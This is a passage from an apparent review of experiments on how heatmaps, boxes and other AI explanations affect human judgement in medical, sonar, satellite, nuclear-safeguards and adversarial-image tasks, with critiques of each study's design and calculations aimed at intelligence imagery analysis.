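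Greater receptiveness helps only when the recommendation is right, and overall accuracy can rise even if doctors accept more wrong recommendations. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so a radiologist who does better with a heatmap than with prototypes might do as well with neither. The doctors did not notice the influence, so an agency cannot learn how heatmaps affect its analysts by asking them.

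Kraft and colleagues' own experiment tested when to give an explanation. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings of sleeping patients. They worked alone, with an AI that gave only its results, or with one that also showed its confidence scores, its threshold for reporting an event, and the parts of the signal that had influenced it. The AI's help came either from the start or afterwards, as a check on work the person had already done. When used as a check, the AI that showed the extra information improved performance at finding individual events by a median of about 30% over the one that gave only results. It also took more time, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

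This study is weak evidence for working first and checking later, an approach that is attractive because the person forms a view before the machine can influence it. The recordings were waveforms, there were only eight participants, and the transparent version differed from the plain one in several ways at once. The researchers also scored people against the same clinical standard that they had used to train the AI, so anyone who followed the AI more closely would tend to score better, whether or not the explanations had improved their judgement.

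### A small survey from 2026

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, tested a wider range of explanations. They asked 33 people to assess chest X-rays with an AI's diagnosis and one of eight types of explanation: a heatmap, a box around the suspicious area, a written report, a chatbot conversation, or a combination of a visual and a written form. Participants saw one right and one wrong diagnosis for each type. Half of the participants trusted the AI's wrong diagnoses, and participants made the most wrong diagnoses when they saw heatmaps.

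These findings are striking, but the survey is too small to be strong evidence. With 33 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Pooling all eight types of explanation adds answers, but they come from the same 33 people. Each type had only one wrong diagnosis, so a poor result for heatmaps may reflect a difficult X-ray rather than the heatmap itself. The 50% covers all the explanations together, so it does not show how many false diagnoses the same people would have trusted without an explanation.

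The participants were also less expert than Wagner and Schlippe suggest by calling them all "physicians". About five were medical students and only about four worked in radiology, so some of the X-rays may have been too difficult for them.

The ratings are more informative because participants also rated having no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, heatmaps scored 2.73 for being understandable, below no explanation (3.24) and a box (3.67). For speed, heatmaps scored 2.06 and no explanation scored 2.64, a statistically significant difference. However, the 2026 review mentions a survey of 97 clinicians who rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and ease of understanding. Such opinions seem to depend on the particular heatmap and the question.

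Participants rated the combination of a box and a written report highest on everything they were asked about, including 4.18 for being understandable. Yet 32% of the diagnoses they made with it were false and another 20% were partly false. One of the survey's illustrations shows how text might in principle expose a mistake. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report beneath it describes a small pneumothorax and never mentions atelectasis. A careful reader can spot that contradiction without looking at the X-ray, which wouldn't be possible with a heatmap because it has no text to compare with the label.

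### From hospitals to imagery analysis

The experiments with clinicians suggest that training reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. The retina specialists improved on the classifier, which an overreliant person could not do. In Jabbour's experiment, the hospital clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they used a biased classifier. An analyst who has studied a country's armoured vehicles for ten years probably resembles the specialists when looking at those vehicles, but the hospital clinicians when a tool labels something outside that field.

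Rare targets make the small shift in the retinal experiment more serious for analysts. Compared with the bar chart alone, the heatmap added 1.2 percentage points to the detection rate and 0.6 points to the rate of false reports. If *π* is the share of images that contain the target, then

extra false reports per extra detection = (0.6/1.2) × (1 − *π*)/*π*

When one image in ten contains the target, the heatmap adds about 4.5 false reports for each additional detection. That rises to about 50 when one image in a hundred contains the target, and about 500 when one in a thousand does. The two differences are uncertain, and people who seldom find anything may become less inclined to report it, so these numbers only illustrate how the trade-off changes as targets become rarer. A doctor might accept 50 unnecessary referrals to save one patient's sight, but an analyst whose report of a missile launcher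 could set off a military response would have to weigh false reports differently.

None of these experiments involved an opponent trying to fool the classifier. Disease does not adapt to the software used to detect it, so a hospital can check a classifier's diagnoses against patients' later outcomes and expect the classifier's mistakes to stay similar as long as the hospital's patients and equipment do. But someone hiding a missile launcher can choose when the classifier will be wrong, and about which object. Jabbour and colleagues designed their faulty classifiers so that the heatmaps would reveal the fault, and many clinicians still missed it. An opponent would have good reason to cause mistakes whose heatmaps look normal.

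## Experiments with sonar, satellite and nuclear-safeguards imagery

Some experiments have used imagery much closer to an intelligence analyst's than bird photos or X-rays are. Most of them tested a machine cue, such as a box around an object. Such a cue can look like an explanation, because a box and a heatmap both draw the eye to one part of the picture, but it shows only that the machine has found something and where, not why. Experiments with boxes can therefore show how people behave when a machine points to the wrong place or to nothing at all, but not whether an explanation would have helped them catch the mistake.

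### Heatmaps for mine hunters

Navies search the seabed for mines with synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes of many pulses into one detailed image. Operators then distinguish mines from harmless objects such as rocks. Classifiers do this almost as well as human experts, but operators hardly accept them, partly because they cannot see how the software reaches its decisions. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), Richard and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help. Operators classified sonar images unaided, with a classifier's help, and with the classifier's help plus a heatmap. This comparison includes the no-explanation baseline that many heatmap studies lack.

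The heatmaps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they slowed the operators down. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a first version of the work from 2022, found the same after measuring how reliably operators classified objects, how often they raised false alarms and how long they took. Half of the operators still saw some use in the heatmaps. HIVE's participants also valued explanations that had hardly helped them, so an agency that chose its tools by asking users might well buy heatmaps that do not help them.

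The heatmaps may have added so little because mine-hunting operators classify an object after they or the software have detected it, so they already know where to look. A heatmap that covers the object shows them its location again, but not whether it is a mine. The zero scores that integrated gradients give to black pixels are also a bigger problem in sonar images, because objects on the seabed cast acoustic shadows whose shape can reveal more than the echo.

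The test was small and could have missed a modest benefit, so it does not prove that heatmaps are useless to mine hunters. Even if they do help, they slowed responses, and an operator clearing a long strip of seabed would lose time on every object.

### Explanations of building damage

After a hurricane or a wildfire, imagery analysts compare satellite pictures from before and after to find damaged buildings. Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, used this task to test explanations much richer than a heatmap. They asked 60 people to grade the damage on a four-step scale from none to destroyed, mark the evidence on the pictures and write an explanation that would convince someone else. They then showed some of these answers to 60 other people as the work of an AI. All the participants were online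 workers who had practised the task only briefly, the first group for 13 minutes on average.

People used four main strategies in their explanations. Some argued from cause, for example that the floodwater around a building must have damaged it. Others compared the pictures from before and after, described how much of the building was damaged, or pointed to how many other structures were damaged.

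Each participant in the second group graded four pairs of pictures and answered five times for each pair: without help from the AI, after seeing its grade, after seeing its marks on the picture, after reading a note on each mark, and after reading an overall explanation. One of the AI's four grades was wrong. Morrison and colleagues compared the second answer with the fifth, so the baseline for the explanation was each person's answer after seeing only the AI's grade.

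When the AI's grade was wrong, people who read causal explanations became more accurate, while people who read any of the other three kinds became less accurate. The causal explanations differed significantly from each of the others (*p* = 0.008, 0.035 and 0.001). Most of the improvement came when the notes appeared. One participant wrote, "disagree with the reasoning, but it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct". This is how explanations are meant to work. A reader who sees no water in the picture can reject a note that attributes the damage to a flood, but a red patch on the roof gives the reader no such claim to check.

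The design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the pictures, because each kind of explanation came with a different pair of pictures. Only 15 people saw each kind with a wrong grade. The causal explanation went with a wildfire, and the first group had found the wildfire pictures the easiest because the fires had burnt the buildings to the ground. People may have seen through the causal explanation because the building was obviously gone. The explanation based on the extent of the damage went with one of the two hardest pairs. Morrison and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by measuring changes instead of absolute accuracy, but this does not correct for bad explanations being easier to reject when the picture is easy.

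The choice of baseline also matters. The four groups' changes in accuracy from the first answer, which participants gave without help, to the last did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.67). The causal explanations may therefore have only reversed the loss of accuracy caused by the wrong grade, without improving on unaided judgement. That would still be useful in a tool that shows a label anyway.

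In another of the four cases, the AI's grade was right but its marks were in the wrong place, much like a misplaced heatmap. The causal group did worst in this case. When the marks appeared, the group's accuracy at placing a pin on the damaged building fell sharply, while their confidence rose. The written notes, shown one step later, did not undo the harm. These results also rest on 15 people and one pair of pictures for each kind of explanation, but they fit Müller's finding that misplaced highlights make people miss real targets.

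Participants rated the explanations most helpful when both the grade and the marks were correct, although they needed explanations least in those cases. When the grade was correct, the kind of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy.

### Boxes around the wrong letter

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and monitoring that check whether countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Much of this work consists of looking through images. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, have run a series of experiments on how machine errors affect the people who do it. The largest set tested only boxes, without explanations or a real classifier. In five experiments, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked online workers to find a letter T in a cloudy grey image. The T had a perfectly centred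 crossbar, while the similar shapes around it had off-centre ones. Each image contained ten letters, and 60% of the images contained a T.

Letters are a long way from missile launchers, but the artificial task let the researchers decide exactly when the machine would be wrong. A real classifier tends to fail on unusual images, which may also be hard for people, so its errors would mix the effect of a wrong box with the effect of a hard image. Matzen and colleagues used three kinds of error:

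- a false alarm, with a box around a wrong letter and no T in the image;
- a miss, with a T in the image but no box;
- a combined error, with a T in the image and a box around a different letter.

Without any help, 37 people answered correctly for 80% of the images and found about 74% of the Ts. With boxes, people did better even when the machine was right only half the time. Matzen and colleagues conclude that a poor machine can still be useful, which is true of overall accuracy. But the scores are less impressive when compared with those of a hypothetical participant who ignores the letters and answers "present" when there is a box and "absent" when there isn't.

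| Machine's accuracy | Following every box | Workers with a record of good work | Ordinary workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | not tested |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | not tested |

The second column can be calculated from the design. Its figures are higher than the machine's accuracy because "present" is still the right answer on the combined errors, where the box is in the wrong place. With the 80% machine, for example, 8 of the 120 images had false alarms, 8 had misses and 8 had combined errors. Someone who followed every box would be wrong only on the 16 false alarms and misses, and right on 87% of the images.

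The workers in the third column had Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, given for consistently good work. They clearly improved on a poor machine, but when the machine was right 95% of the time they did no better than someone who followed it blindly. The ordinary workers, who saw the same images in a later experiment, barely improved on blind following at any level of machine accuracy. Their 87% with the 80% machine is still seven points above what people achieved without help. A manager who looked only at that comparison would call the tool a success and not notice that the people checking it were correcting few of its mistakes on balance.

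### Why people overlook misses

To show where checking failed, the table gives the share of the system's false alarms that people accepted and the share of its missed Ts that they also missed.

| | Machine 70% right | Machine 80% right | Machine 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master workers: false alarms accepted | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| Master workers: misses overlooked | 34% | 33% | 48% |
| Ordinary workers: false alarms accepted | 59% | 67% | 45% |
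| Ordinary workers: misses overlooked | 72% | 80% | 70% |

People without any help overlooked about 26% of the Ts. With help, even the master workers overlooked more than that when the machine had missed the T. People thus seem to have taken the absence of a box to mean that there was no T. An earlier Sandia experiment did not show this effect. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, a set of 2020 slides by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that people found 75% of unmarked Ts, against 74% without help. When the box was around the wrong letter, they recognised only about 68% of the images with a T, so a misleading box can do harm even when a missing one does not.

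Response times help distinguish carelessness from an unsuccessful search. In Matzen and colleagues' third experiment, people who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it. They apparently had not looked closely at the letter in the box, although one glance would have been enough. With misses, right and wrong answers took about equally long, which suggests that people searched for the T and failed to find it. Both the people who accepted false alarms and those who failed to find the T over-relied by the definitions used for overreliance, but only the former showed automation bias.

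Participants also differed from one another more than the averages suggest. Most people in the third experiment rejected all or nearly all of the false alarms, while a minority accepted all or nearly all of them. When the machine's only errors were false alarms, this minority was five people with the 70% machine and 11, about a third of the group, with the 90% machine. An agency that measured only its analysts' average could conclude that they all needed slightly more training when a few of them had stopped checking.

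Heatmaps are badly suited to revealing missed targets, the errors that people overlooked most. Tools normally show a heatmap to explain a label, and a missed target has no label. Software could compute a heatmap for "tank" on an image in which it had found no tank, but the analyst would have to ask for it, and would do so only if they already suspected a miss.

### Rarer errors and different instructions

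Matzen and colleagues expected people to notice fewer errors as the machine improved. As predicted, the master workers accepted significantly more false alarms from the 95% machine than from the 50% one. This fits many earlier studies in which people missed rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. The pattern was unclear in the later experiments with ordinary workers, partly because they overlooked so many errors at every level. Each person also saw only four errors of each kind from the 90% machine and two from the 95% machine.

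The mix of errors also seemed to matter. When the 90% machine made eight false alarms and four misses, people caught 89% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. When it made four false alarms and eight misses, they caught only 50% and 26%. Matzen and colleagues think that obvious errors keep people alert, although the difference for misses was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). This idea poorly fits the result from another group in the same experiment, whose machine made 12 false alarms and no misses, yet who caught only 64% of the false alarms. Each group had about 30 people, so a few who never checked could change these averages substantially.

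Some changes to the instructions helped people find more of the Ts that the machine had missed, though they still overlooked most of them. People who were told that the most important part of the job was to classify the images without a T correctly spent longer on images without a box. They found about 42% of the missed Ts on average across the three levels of machine accuracy, compared with 26% for people who were told that all images mattered equally. A general request to look out for the machine's errors raised the figure to 37%. A specific warning that the machine might miss Ts raised it only to 31%, which was not a significant improvement. Giving people their own job, such as confirming that the empty images are empty, therefore worked at least as well as warning them about the machine.

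The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about finding the letter T. In the first experiment, 21 of the 57 answered at random and were excluded. Analysts who are accountable for their reports would surely check more carefully, so the size of the effects should not be assumed to apply to them. The difference between false alarms and misses is more likely to apply, because judging one marked object is easier than searching a whole picture.

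### False alarms or misses

Because of this difference, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia (2022), in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, advise developers to lower the score at which a machine marks a target, so that it misses fewer targets, even though it will raise more false alarms. They argue that people can correct a false alarm more easily than a miss and that, in safeguards work, a second analyst will usually review a positive finding. They warn, however, that people stop paying attention to a machine that raises too many false alarms.

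How good the trade is depends on how many false alarms each newly marked target costs. Call that number *k*. Let *f* be the share of false alarms that people accept, *h* the share of marked targets that they report and *m* the share of unmarked targets that they find anyway. Then

extra false reports per extra target found = *k* × *f* / (*h* − *m*)

For the master workers with the 90% machine, *f* was 0.11, *m* was 0.52 and *h* was close to 0.99. If each newly marked target came with ten new false alarms, people would make about 2.3 false reports for each additional target they found. For the ordinary workers, with *f* at 0.45 and *m* at 0.30, they would make about 6.5. As with the retinal heatmaps, this ratio rises as targets become rarer. With a hundred new false alarms for each newly marked target, both numbers would be ten times as high. The advice is reasonable where targets are fairly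 common or a miss would be disastrous, but this calculation should be done before following it.

In 2017, Kneusel and Mozer tested a display that shades each region of an image according to the classifier's confidence that it contains a target, so weak candidates remain faintly visible. People searched better with this "soft highlighting" than with hard boxes, which are drawn only around regions that score above a threshold. Soft highlighting looks like a heatmap but is a cue to where targets may be, so this result is not evidence for Grad-CAM-style heatmaps.

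### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

The Sandia team also used a task closer to safeguards work, described in a 2022 paper by Gastelum and colleagues. People searched publicly available photographs for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, curved towers found at many power stations. The other objects included smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Again there were only boxes, and the simulated machine was right 80% of the time. Online workers did the task first, followed by a small number of nuclear experts from Sandia.

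Correct boxes helped the online workers most, but errors also hurt them most. Both false alarms and misses made them less accurate than they were without the machine. When the machine erred, the experts were no less accurate than they were without aid. Correct output made the experts more accurate too, even when the machine correctly showed no box and the screen therefore looked the same as it did without aid.

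The experts seem to have taken the machine's good advice and ignored the bad, which is the aim of every tool of this kind. But there were so few of them that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss, and the task was simple for anyone who knew the shape of a cooling tower. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the 2021 final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, also reports that novices relied on the machine more than experts did for the most difficult images. This suggests that people rely on the machine when they cannot decide for themselves. If so, experts would do the same once the images became hard enough for them, and the 2022 paper predicts this for safeguards analysts who have to judge unfamiliar equipment.

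Results from the letter task did not always hold for the towers. According to slides by Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021), *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, adding machine output made people more accurate on images without a T but less accurate on photographs without a cooling tower. A false box around an off-centre letter is easy to dismiss, but one around a smokestack may persuade someone who is unsure what a cooling tower looks like. Divis and colleagues conclude in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* that developers need to test a machine's effect on people in the setting where they will use it, especially when the target is hard to define. Many intelligence targets, such as a "possible command post", are hard to define because they have no simple identifying feature like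 the T's centred crossbar.

### Testing working analysts

None of these experiments tested heatmaps with working analysts of satellite or aerial imagery. The mine hunters saw heatmaps, but on sonar images. Online workers graded the satellite pictures, and the explanations they saw came from other people. The nuclear experts had professional knowledge of the targets, but they saw boxes on ordinary photographs. An agency that wants to know how heatmaps affect its own analysts has to either combine these results with those from clinicians, which involves a good deal of guesswork, or run the experiment itself.

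Such an experiment would need a no-explanation baseline and many wrong labels. Suppose that a heatmap raises the wrong-acceptance rate from *w*₁ = 40% to *w*₂ = 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*w*₁(1 − *w*₁) + *w*₂(1 − *w*₂)] / (*w*₂ − *w*₁)² ≈ 384

decisions about wrong labels. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and each analyst judges 200 images, each analyst meets ten wrong labels, and each group needs about 39 analysts. With a classifier that is right 99% of the time, it needs about 192. The true numbers are higher, because one analyst's decisions tend to resemble each other.

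Few agencies could spare that many analysts, so researchers have reason to make half of the labels wrong, as Kim and colleagues did in HIVE, because the experiment then needs fewer people. But Matzen and colleagues' master workers were better at catching false alarms when the machine was often wrong, and analysts who see mistakes in half of the images would probably become suspicious too. Such an experiment may therefore overstate how well the same analysts would catch mistakes at work, where a good classifier might go a whole morning without making one.

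## Images made to deceive: what heatmaps show and what people do

An opponent can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it slightly, often too slightly for a viewer to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial image. People still have a good chance of catching the error because the picture looks much the same to them. A heatmap could improve that chance by showing that the classifier relied on something odd, or reduce it by making the wrong label look well founded.

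The main experiment on this is in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). It recruited 320 lay people online, of whom 161 judged ImageNet pictures, mostly of everyday things, and 159 judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. Participants saw a picture with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, a common classifier, and answered yes or no on whether the label was right, much as an analyst decides whether to accept a detection. Before each picture they read a short definition of the label and saw three training images of that class, so unlike most participants in HIVE they knew what the label meant.

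Each person worked with one of five displays. The no-explanation baseline showed the label and score alone, and the other four each added one thing:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the picture that gives the label the highest score;
- a heatmap from a separate program that marks whatever object stands out and never consults the classifier;
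- three nearest-neighbour examples.

A third of the pictures were unaltered images that the classifier had labelled correctly, a third were unaltered images that it had mislabelled, and a third were adversarial. Participants saw a random mix, without any warning about the altered pictures. Nguyen and colleagues chose the pictures so that high confidence scores were as common among wrong labels as among right ones. This meant that a high score was no evidence that a label was correct, although it is some evidence in ordinary use.

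### Altered pictures of everyday objects

The table shows how often people accepted each kind of label on the ImageNet pictures, and how often they decided correctly overall.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted, unaltered pictures | Wrong labels accepted, adversarial pictures | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score | 86% | 39% | 29% | 72.4% |
| With Grad-CAM | 89% | 41% | 30% | 72.6% |
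| With extremal perturbation | 87% | 40% | 25% | 73.9% |
| With classifier-blind heatmap | 84% | 40% | 28% | 72.1% |
| With nearest-neighbour examples | 89% | 37% | 25% | 76.1% |

The figures for unaltered pictures come from the supplement to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Those for adversarial pictures are estimates. Because a third of the pictures were adversarial,

accuracy on adversarial pictures ≈ 3 × overall accuracy − 2 × accuracy on unaltered pictures.

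For the nearest-neighbour display this gives 75.06%, and the published figure is 75.07%.

On everyday pictures, people with explanations did roughly as well as people with the confidence score alone, or somewhat better. People with nearest-neighbour examples were significantly more accurate than people with Grad-CAM or the classifier-blind heatmap. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. People did about as well with a map that had no information about the classifier as with Grad-CAM, which suggests that they learned little from Grad-CAM about this particular classifier.

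One of the adversarial pictures shows how examples could help. The classifier labelled a bee-eater, a slender colourful bird, as a lorikeet. The heatmaps marked parts of the bird, which fits either label. The examples showed real lorikeets, and the bird in the picture lacked their blue and orange pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on everyday pictures. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps decided correctly 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw nearest-neighbour examples 76.7%. On adversarial pictures alone, the Grad-CAM group was right in 32 of 46 cases and the nearest-neighbour group in 47 of 64, a gap of about four percentage points that could easily be chance. There was no baseline group of researchers, but lay people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 72.6%, so knowing how the method works brought no obvious benefit. The researchers were experts on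 classifiers and not on the objects in the pictures, so their results are weak evidence of how an agency's analysts would do.

### Altered pictures of dogs

The results were worse for dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted, unaltered pictures | Wrong labels accepted, adversarial pictures | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
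| Label and score | 75% | 58% | 32% | 61.7% |
| With Grad-CAM | 78% | 61% | 35% | 60.6% |
| With extremal perturbation | 79% | 68% | 41% | 56.7% |
| With classifier-blind heatmap | 71% | 54% | 33% | 61.7% |
| With nearest-neighbour examples | 80% | 67% | 42% | 57.2% |

On the adversarial pictures, people accepted more wrong labels with every type of explanation than with the label and score alone. The increase was around ten points with extremal perturbation and nearest-neighbour examples, four with Grad-CAM and one with the classifier-blind map. A rough calculation that treats each decision as independent gives these differences a margin of error of about seven points, so the ten-point increases are probably real, while the smaller ones could be chance. The published significance tests, which cover all the dog pictures together, are consistent with this. People shown extremal perturbation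 or examples were significantly less accurate than the baseline group, but people shown Grad-CAM were not.

In one adversarial picture, the classifier called a cocker spaniel a Bedlington terrier. Both heatmaps computed from the classifier concentrated on the dog's belly, and the nearest-neighbour examples showed dogs of an almost identical breed. In another picture, the classifier called a collie a Shetland sheepdog, and the heatmaps concentrated on its face. A layperson would see nothing wrong with these explanations.

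The classifier-blind heatmap did better partly because it looked worse, which led people to reject more labels, including correct ones. It tended to mark the whole dog, or sometimes an irrelevant area. Half of the labels on unaltered dog pictures were correct. People who saw this heatmap accepted 62.7% of them, compared with 66.7% in the baseline group, 69.1% with Grad-CAM and over 73% with extremal perturbation or examples.

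Signal detection measures show that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the classifier's labels. On the unaltered dog pictures, sensitivity was about 0.47 in the baseline group, 0.50 with Grad-CAM, 0.39 with examples and 0.35 with extremal perturbation. The criterion, which is lower when people accept more readily, fell from −0.44 in the baseline group to −0.52 with Grad-CAM and −0.63 with the other two. An opponent would benefit most from the classifier's confident mistakes. When the classifier mislabelled an unaltered dog picture with a score of at least 0.8, the baseline group accepted 74% of the labels and people with extremal perturbation accepted 85%.

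People caught adversarial errors more often than ordinary ones, even though Nguyen and colleagues describe the adversarial dogs as their hardest task. An ordinary mistake often happens because the dog resembles another breed, whereas an adversarial alteration can make the classifier mislabel even an easy picture. The selection of participants may also have contributed. To exclude careless people, the researchers dropped anyone who failed too many of ten check pictures, and in the dog experiment the clearly mislabelled ones were themselves adversarial.

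A real opponent would probably deceive people more effectively than these pictures did. Nguyen and colleagues included adversarial pictures with low confidence scores, which an opponent would have no reason to use because an analyst might question them. They also did not try to choose the most believable wrong label for each picture.

### How average accuracy hides the harm

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on unaltered dog pictures if right and wrong labels appeared in their natural proportions, with about 82.5% right. Accuracy was highest with nearest-neighbour examples, at 82.9%, compared with 76.5% with the label and score alone. The same display led people to accept the most wrong labels on adversarial dogs. It did well on unaltered pictures because it encouraged people to accept labels and most labels were right. Someone who accepted every label would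 have scored almost as high.

Let *q* be the share of pictures that an opponent has altered. Using the two sets of results,

accuracy with examples = (1 − *q*) × 82.9% + *q* × 58.1%

accuracy without them = (1 − *q*) × 76.5% + *q* × 68.5%

The examples give higher average accuracy until *q* reaches about 38%, so an agency that chose its display on that basis would pick them even if an opponent had tampered with a third of its imagery. But its analysts would then accept 42% of the labels on altered pictures instead of 32%, and those are the pictures the opponent most wants them to misread.

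The calculation assumes that the changes affect only the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues assumed the same, because the visible traces in their pictures were very small. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gives some reason to doubt this. People who had only a short time to look were more likely to choose a particular label when the picture had been altered to make a classifier choose it. This does not undermine the comparison between displays, since every group saw pictures from the same set. But an analyst hurrying through a large batch may be a less independent check on the classifier than the experiment implies.

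### Unaltered photographs that fool classifiers

Heatmaps did much better in an experiment with natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers mislabel with high confidence but people find easy. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each of 89 pictures. When the classifier was wrong, the two options were its label and the true one. For example, it had mislabeled an accordion as a vacuum cleaner in an ordinary test photograph, and another accordion as a breastplate in a natural adversarial one.

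Four groups of 40 participants saw no explanation, heatmaps, example images, or both. Folke and colleagues report that the log-odds of predicting an error on a natural adversarial image were −1.06 without an explanation, and that heatmaps added 1.01. The formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts log-odds *x* to a probability, which is 26% without an explanation and 49% with heatmaps. The table gives the probabilities for the other conditions, for a typical participant and label.

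| Share predicted correctly | No explanation | Heatmaps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Classifier wrong, ordinary photograph | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Classifier wrong, natural adversarial image | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Heatmaps helped with both kinds of error, and significantly more with the natural adversarial images. Folke and colleagues think this is because the classifier attends to strange features in these images, and the heatmap shows this. Examples helped less, though still significantly on natural adversarial images. Folke and colleagues say heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples on these images, but their coefficients (1.01 and 0.46) show a benefit only a little over twice as large.

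Even with a heatmap, people predicted only about half of these errors, no more than they would have by chance. Without one, they did worse, because they confidently expected the classifier to be right. Heatmaps also helped people distinguish the classifier's errors from its correct answers. If predicting that "the classifier will give the true label" counts as acceptance, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, a clearer gain than in the same group's larger experiment on ordinary pictures.

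The contrast with the dog pictures fits Müller's review, where heatmaps helped mostly in AI-focused tasks. Folke's participants were given the true label and only had to guess how the classifier had labeled the accordion. Nguyen's participants had to decide whether the dog was a Shetland sheepdog, and a heatmap highlighting the dog's face helps with that only if the viewer already knows how the faces of the two breeds differ.

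Müller adds that familiarity may play a part, suggesting that heatmaps make people more likely to agree with the classifier when they do not know the object. The results of Nguyen and colleagues partly support her. Their participants said they knew the class in 79% of the ImageNet cases but only 43% of the dog cases, and the explanations did harm only with dogs. Within the dog experiment, however, people were no more accurate on the breeds they said they knew. Evidently, people can know of a breed without being able to distinguish it from a similar one. Grad-CAM also made almost no difference on everyday pictures when the task was to judge the label, so familiarity alone did not make it useful.

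An analyst who must distinguish two variants of a missile launcher is more like the people judging dogs than like Folke's participants. The strange features that exposed Folke's classifier were also accidental, and an opponent would try to avoid them.

### Alterations that affect the heatmap

Some published alterations to images change the label but leave a plausible heatmap, and others change the heatmap itself. A plausible heatmap can remain even when the alteration is designed only to change the label. Nguyen and colleagues altered their pictures this way, and the heatmaps stayed on the dogs. In an example from Stock and Cisse, a slight alteration made the classifier label a jeep as an ambulance, and the explanation moved to a red cross that was really in the picture, which a viewer would accept as evidence for an ambulance.

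*A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) reports the other kind of deceptive image. Its altered images look virtually identical to the originals, but each produces the heatmap of a different picture. An opponent might use this to discredit a correct label, since an analyst who sees "missile launcher" with the red patch on an empty field has an apparent reason to reject it. A developer who uses heatmaps to find faults in a classifier could also search for a fault that does not exist.

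Whether such images would deceive people is largely unknown. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that earlier researchers had shown how easily tiny changes could alter heatmaps but had not tested the effect on the people who use them, and this still appears to be the case. Their own experiment used images altered to change the classifier's label, with no attempt to control the heatmap. It is the best available evidence on the first kind of alteration but provides none on the second.

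Research on accidental distortion is a partial substitute for research on images made to deceive. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied pictures degraded by blur, colour shifts or poor light. The more blurred a picture was, the more its Grad-CAM map differed from the map for the sharp version. In one photograph of a person with a fish, the map for the label "fish" moved to the person or the background. The researchers trained a network to take a blurred picture and produce roughly the map for the sharp version. In two experiments, people did their tasks better with the corrected maps and found them more truthful and more helpful.

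Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim warn that a wrong map can make people reject a correct label. A deliberate attack on the heatmap would aim for this reaction, so their results make such an attack look plausible. They do not show how well it would work, because viewers can see that a picture is blurred and suspect that something may be wrong, while a good adversarial image gives no such warning. Haze, motion and low light in satellite and aerial pictures could also misplace a heatmap, so an analyst could not take a misplaced heatmap as a sign of tampering.

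### Generated and edited pictures

An opponent can also supply a picture of something that never existed, or insert an object into a real photograph. The danger is greater with pictures from social media or unfamiliar suppliers than with those from an agency's own satellites. Classifiers called detectors label a picture real or fake, and their developers may add a heatmap to show which part of the picture led to a "fake" label.

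Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested whether such heatmaps reflect what the detector responds to. Their pictures resemble the photographs that customers attach to reviews in an online marketplace, where someone can use a fake to get a refund. They ran a deletion test on each map, using blur instead of black patches, and compared the fall in the detector's score with the fall for a random map. If a map does no better than a random one, the test gives no evidence that the map shows what matters to the detector.

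The table shows how much more the score fell, on average, than it did with the random map, for 200 real photographs with AI edits and 60 fully generated images. An asterisk marks a result that differs from the random map's by more than chance would explain.

| Map | Edited pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176* | +0.113* |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119* | +0.069* |
| LayerCAM, a Grad-CAM variant | +0.025 | +0.015 |
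| Grad-CAM adapted to this detector type | +0.006 | −0.042* |
| Grad-CAM++, another variant | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Blob in the centre of the picture | +0.037 | −0.058* |

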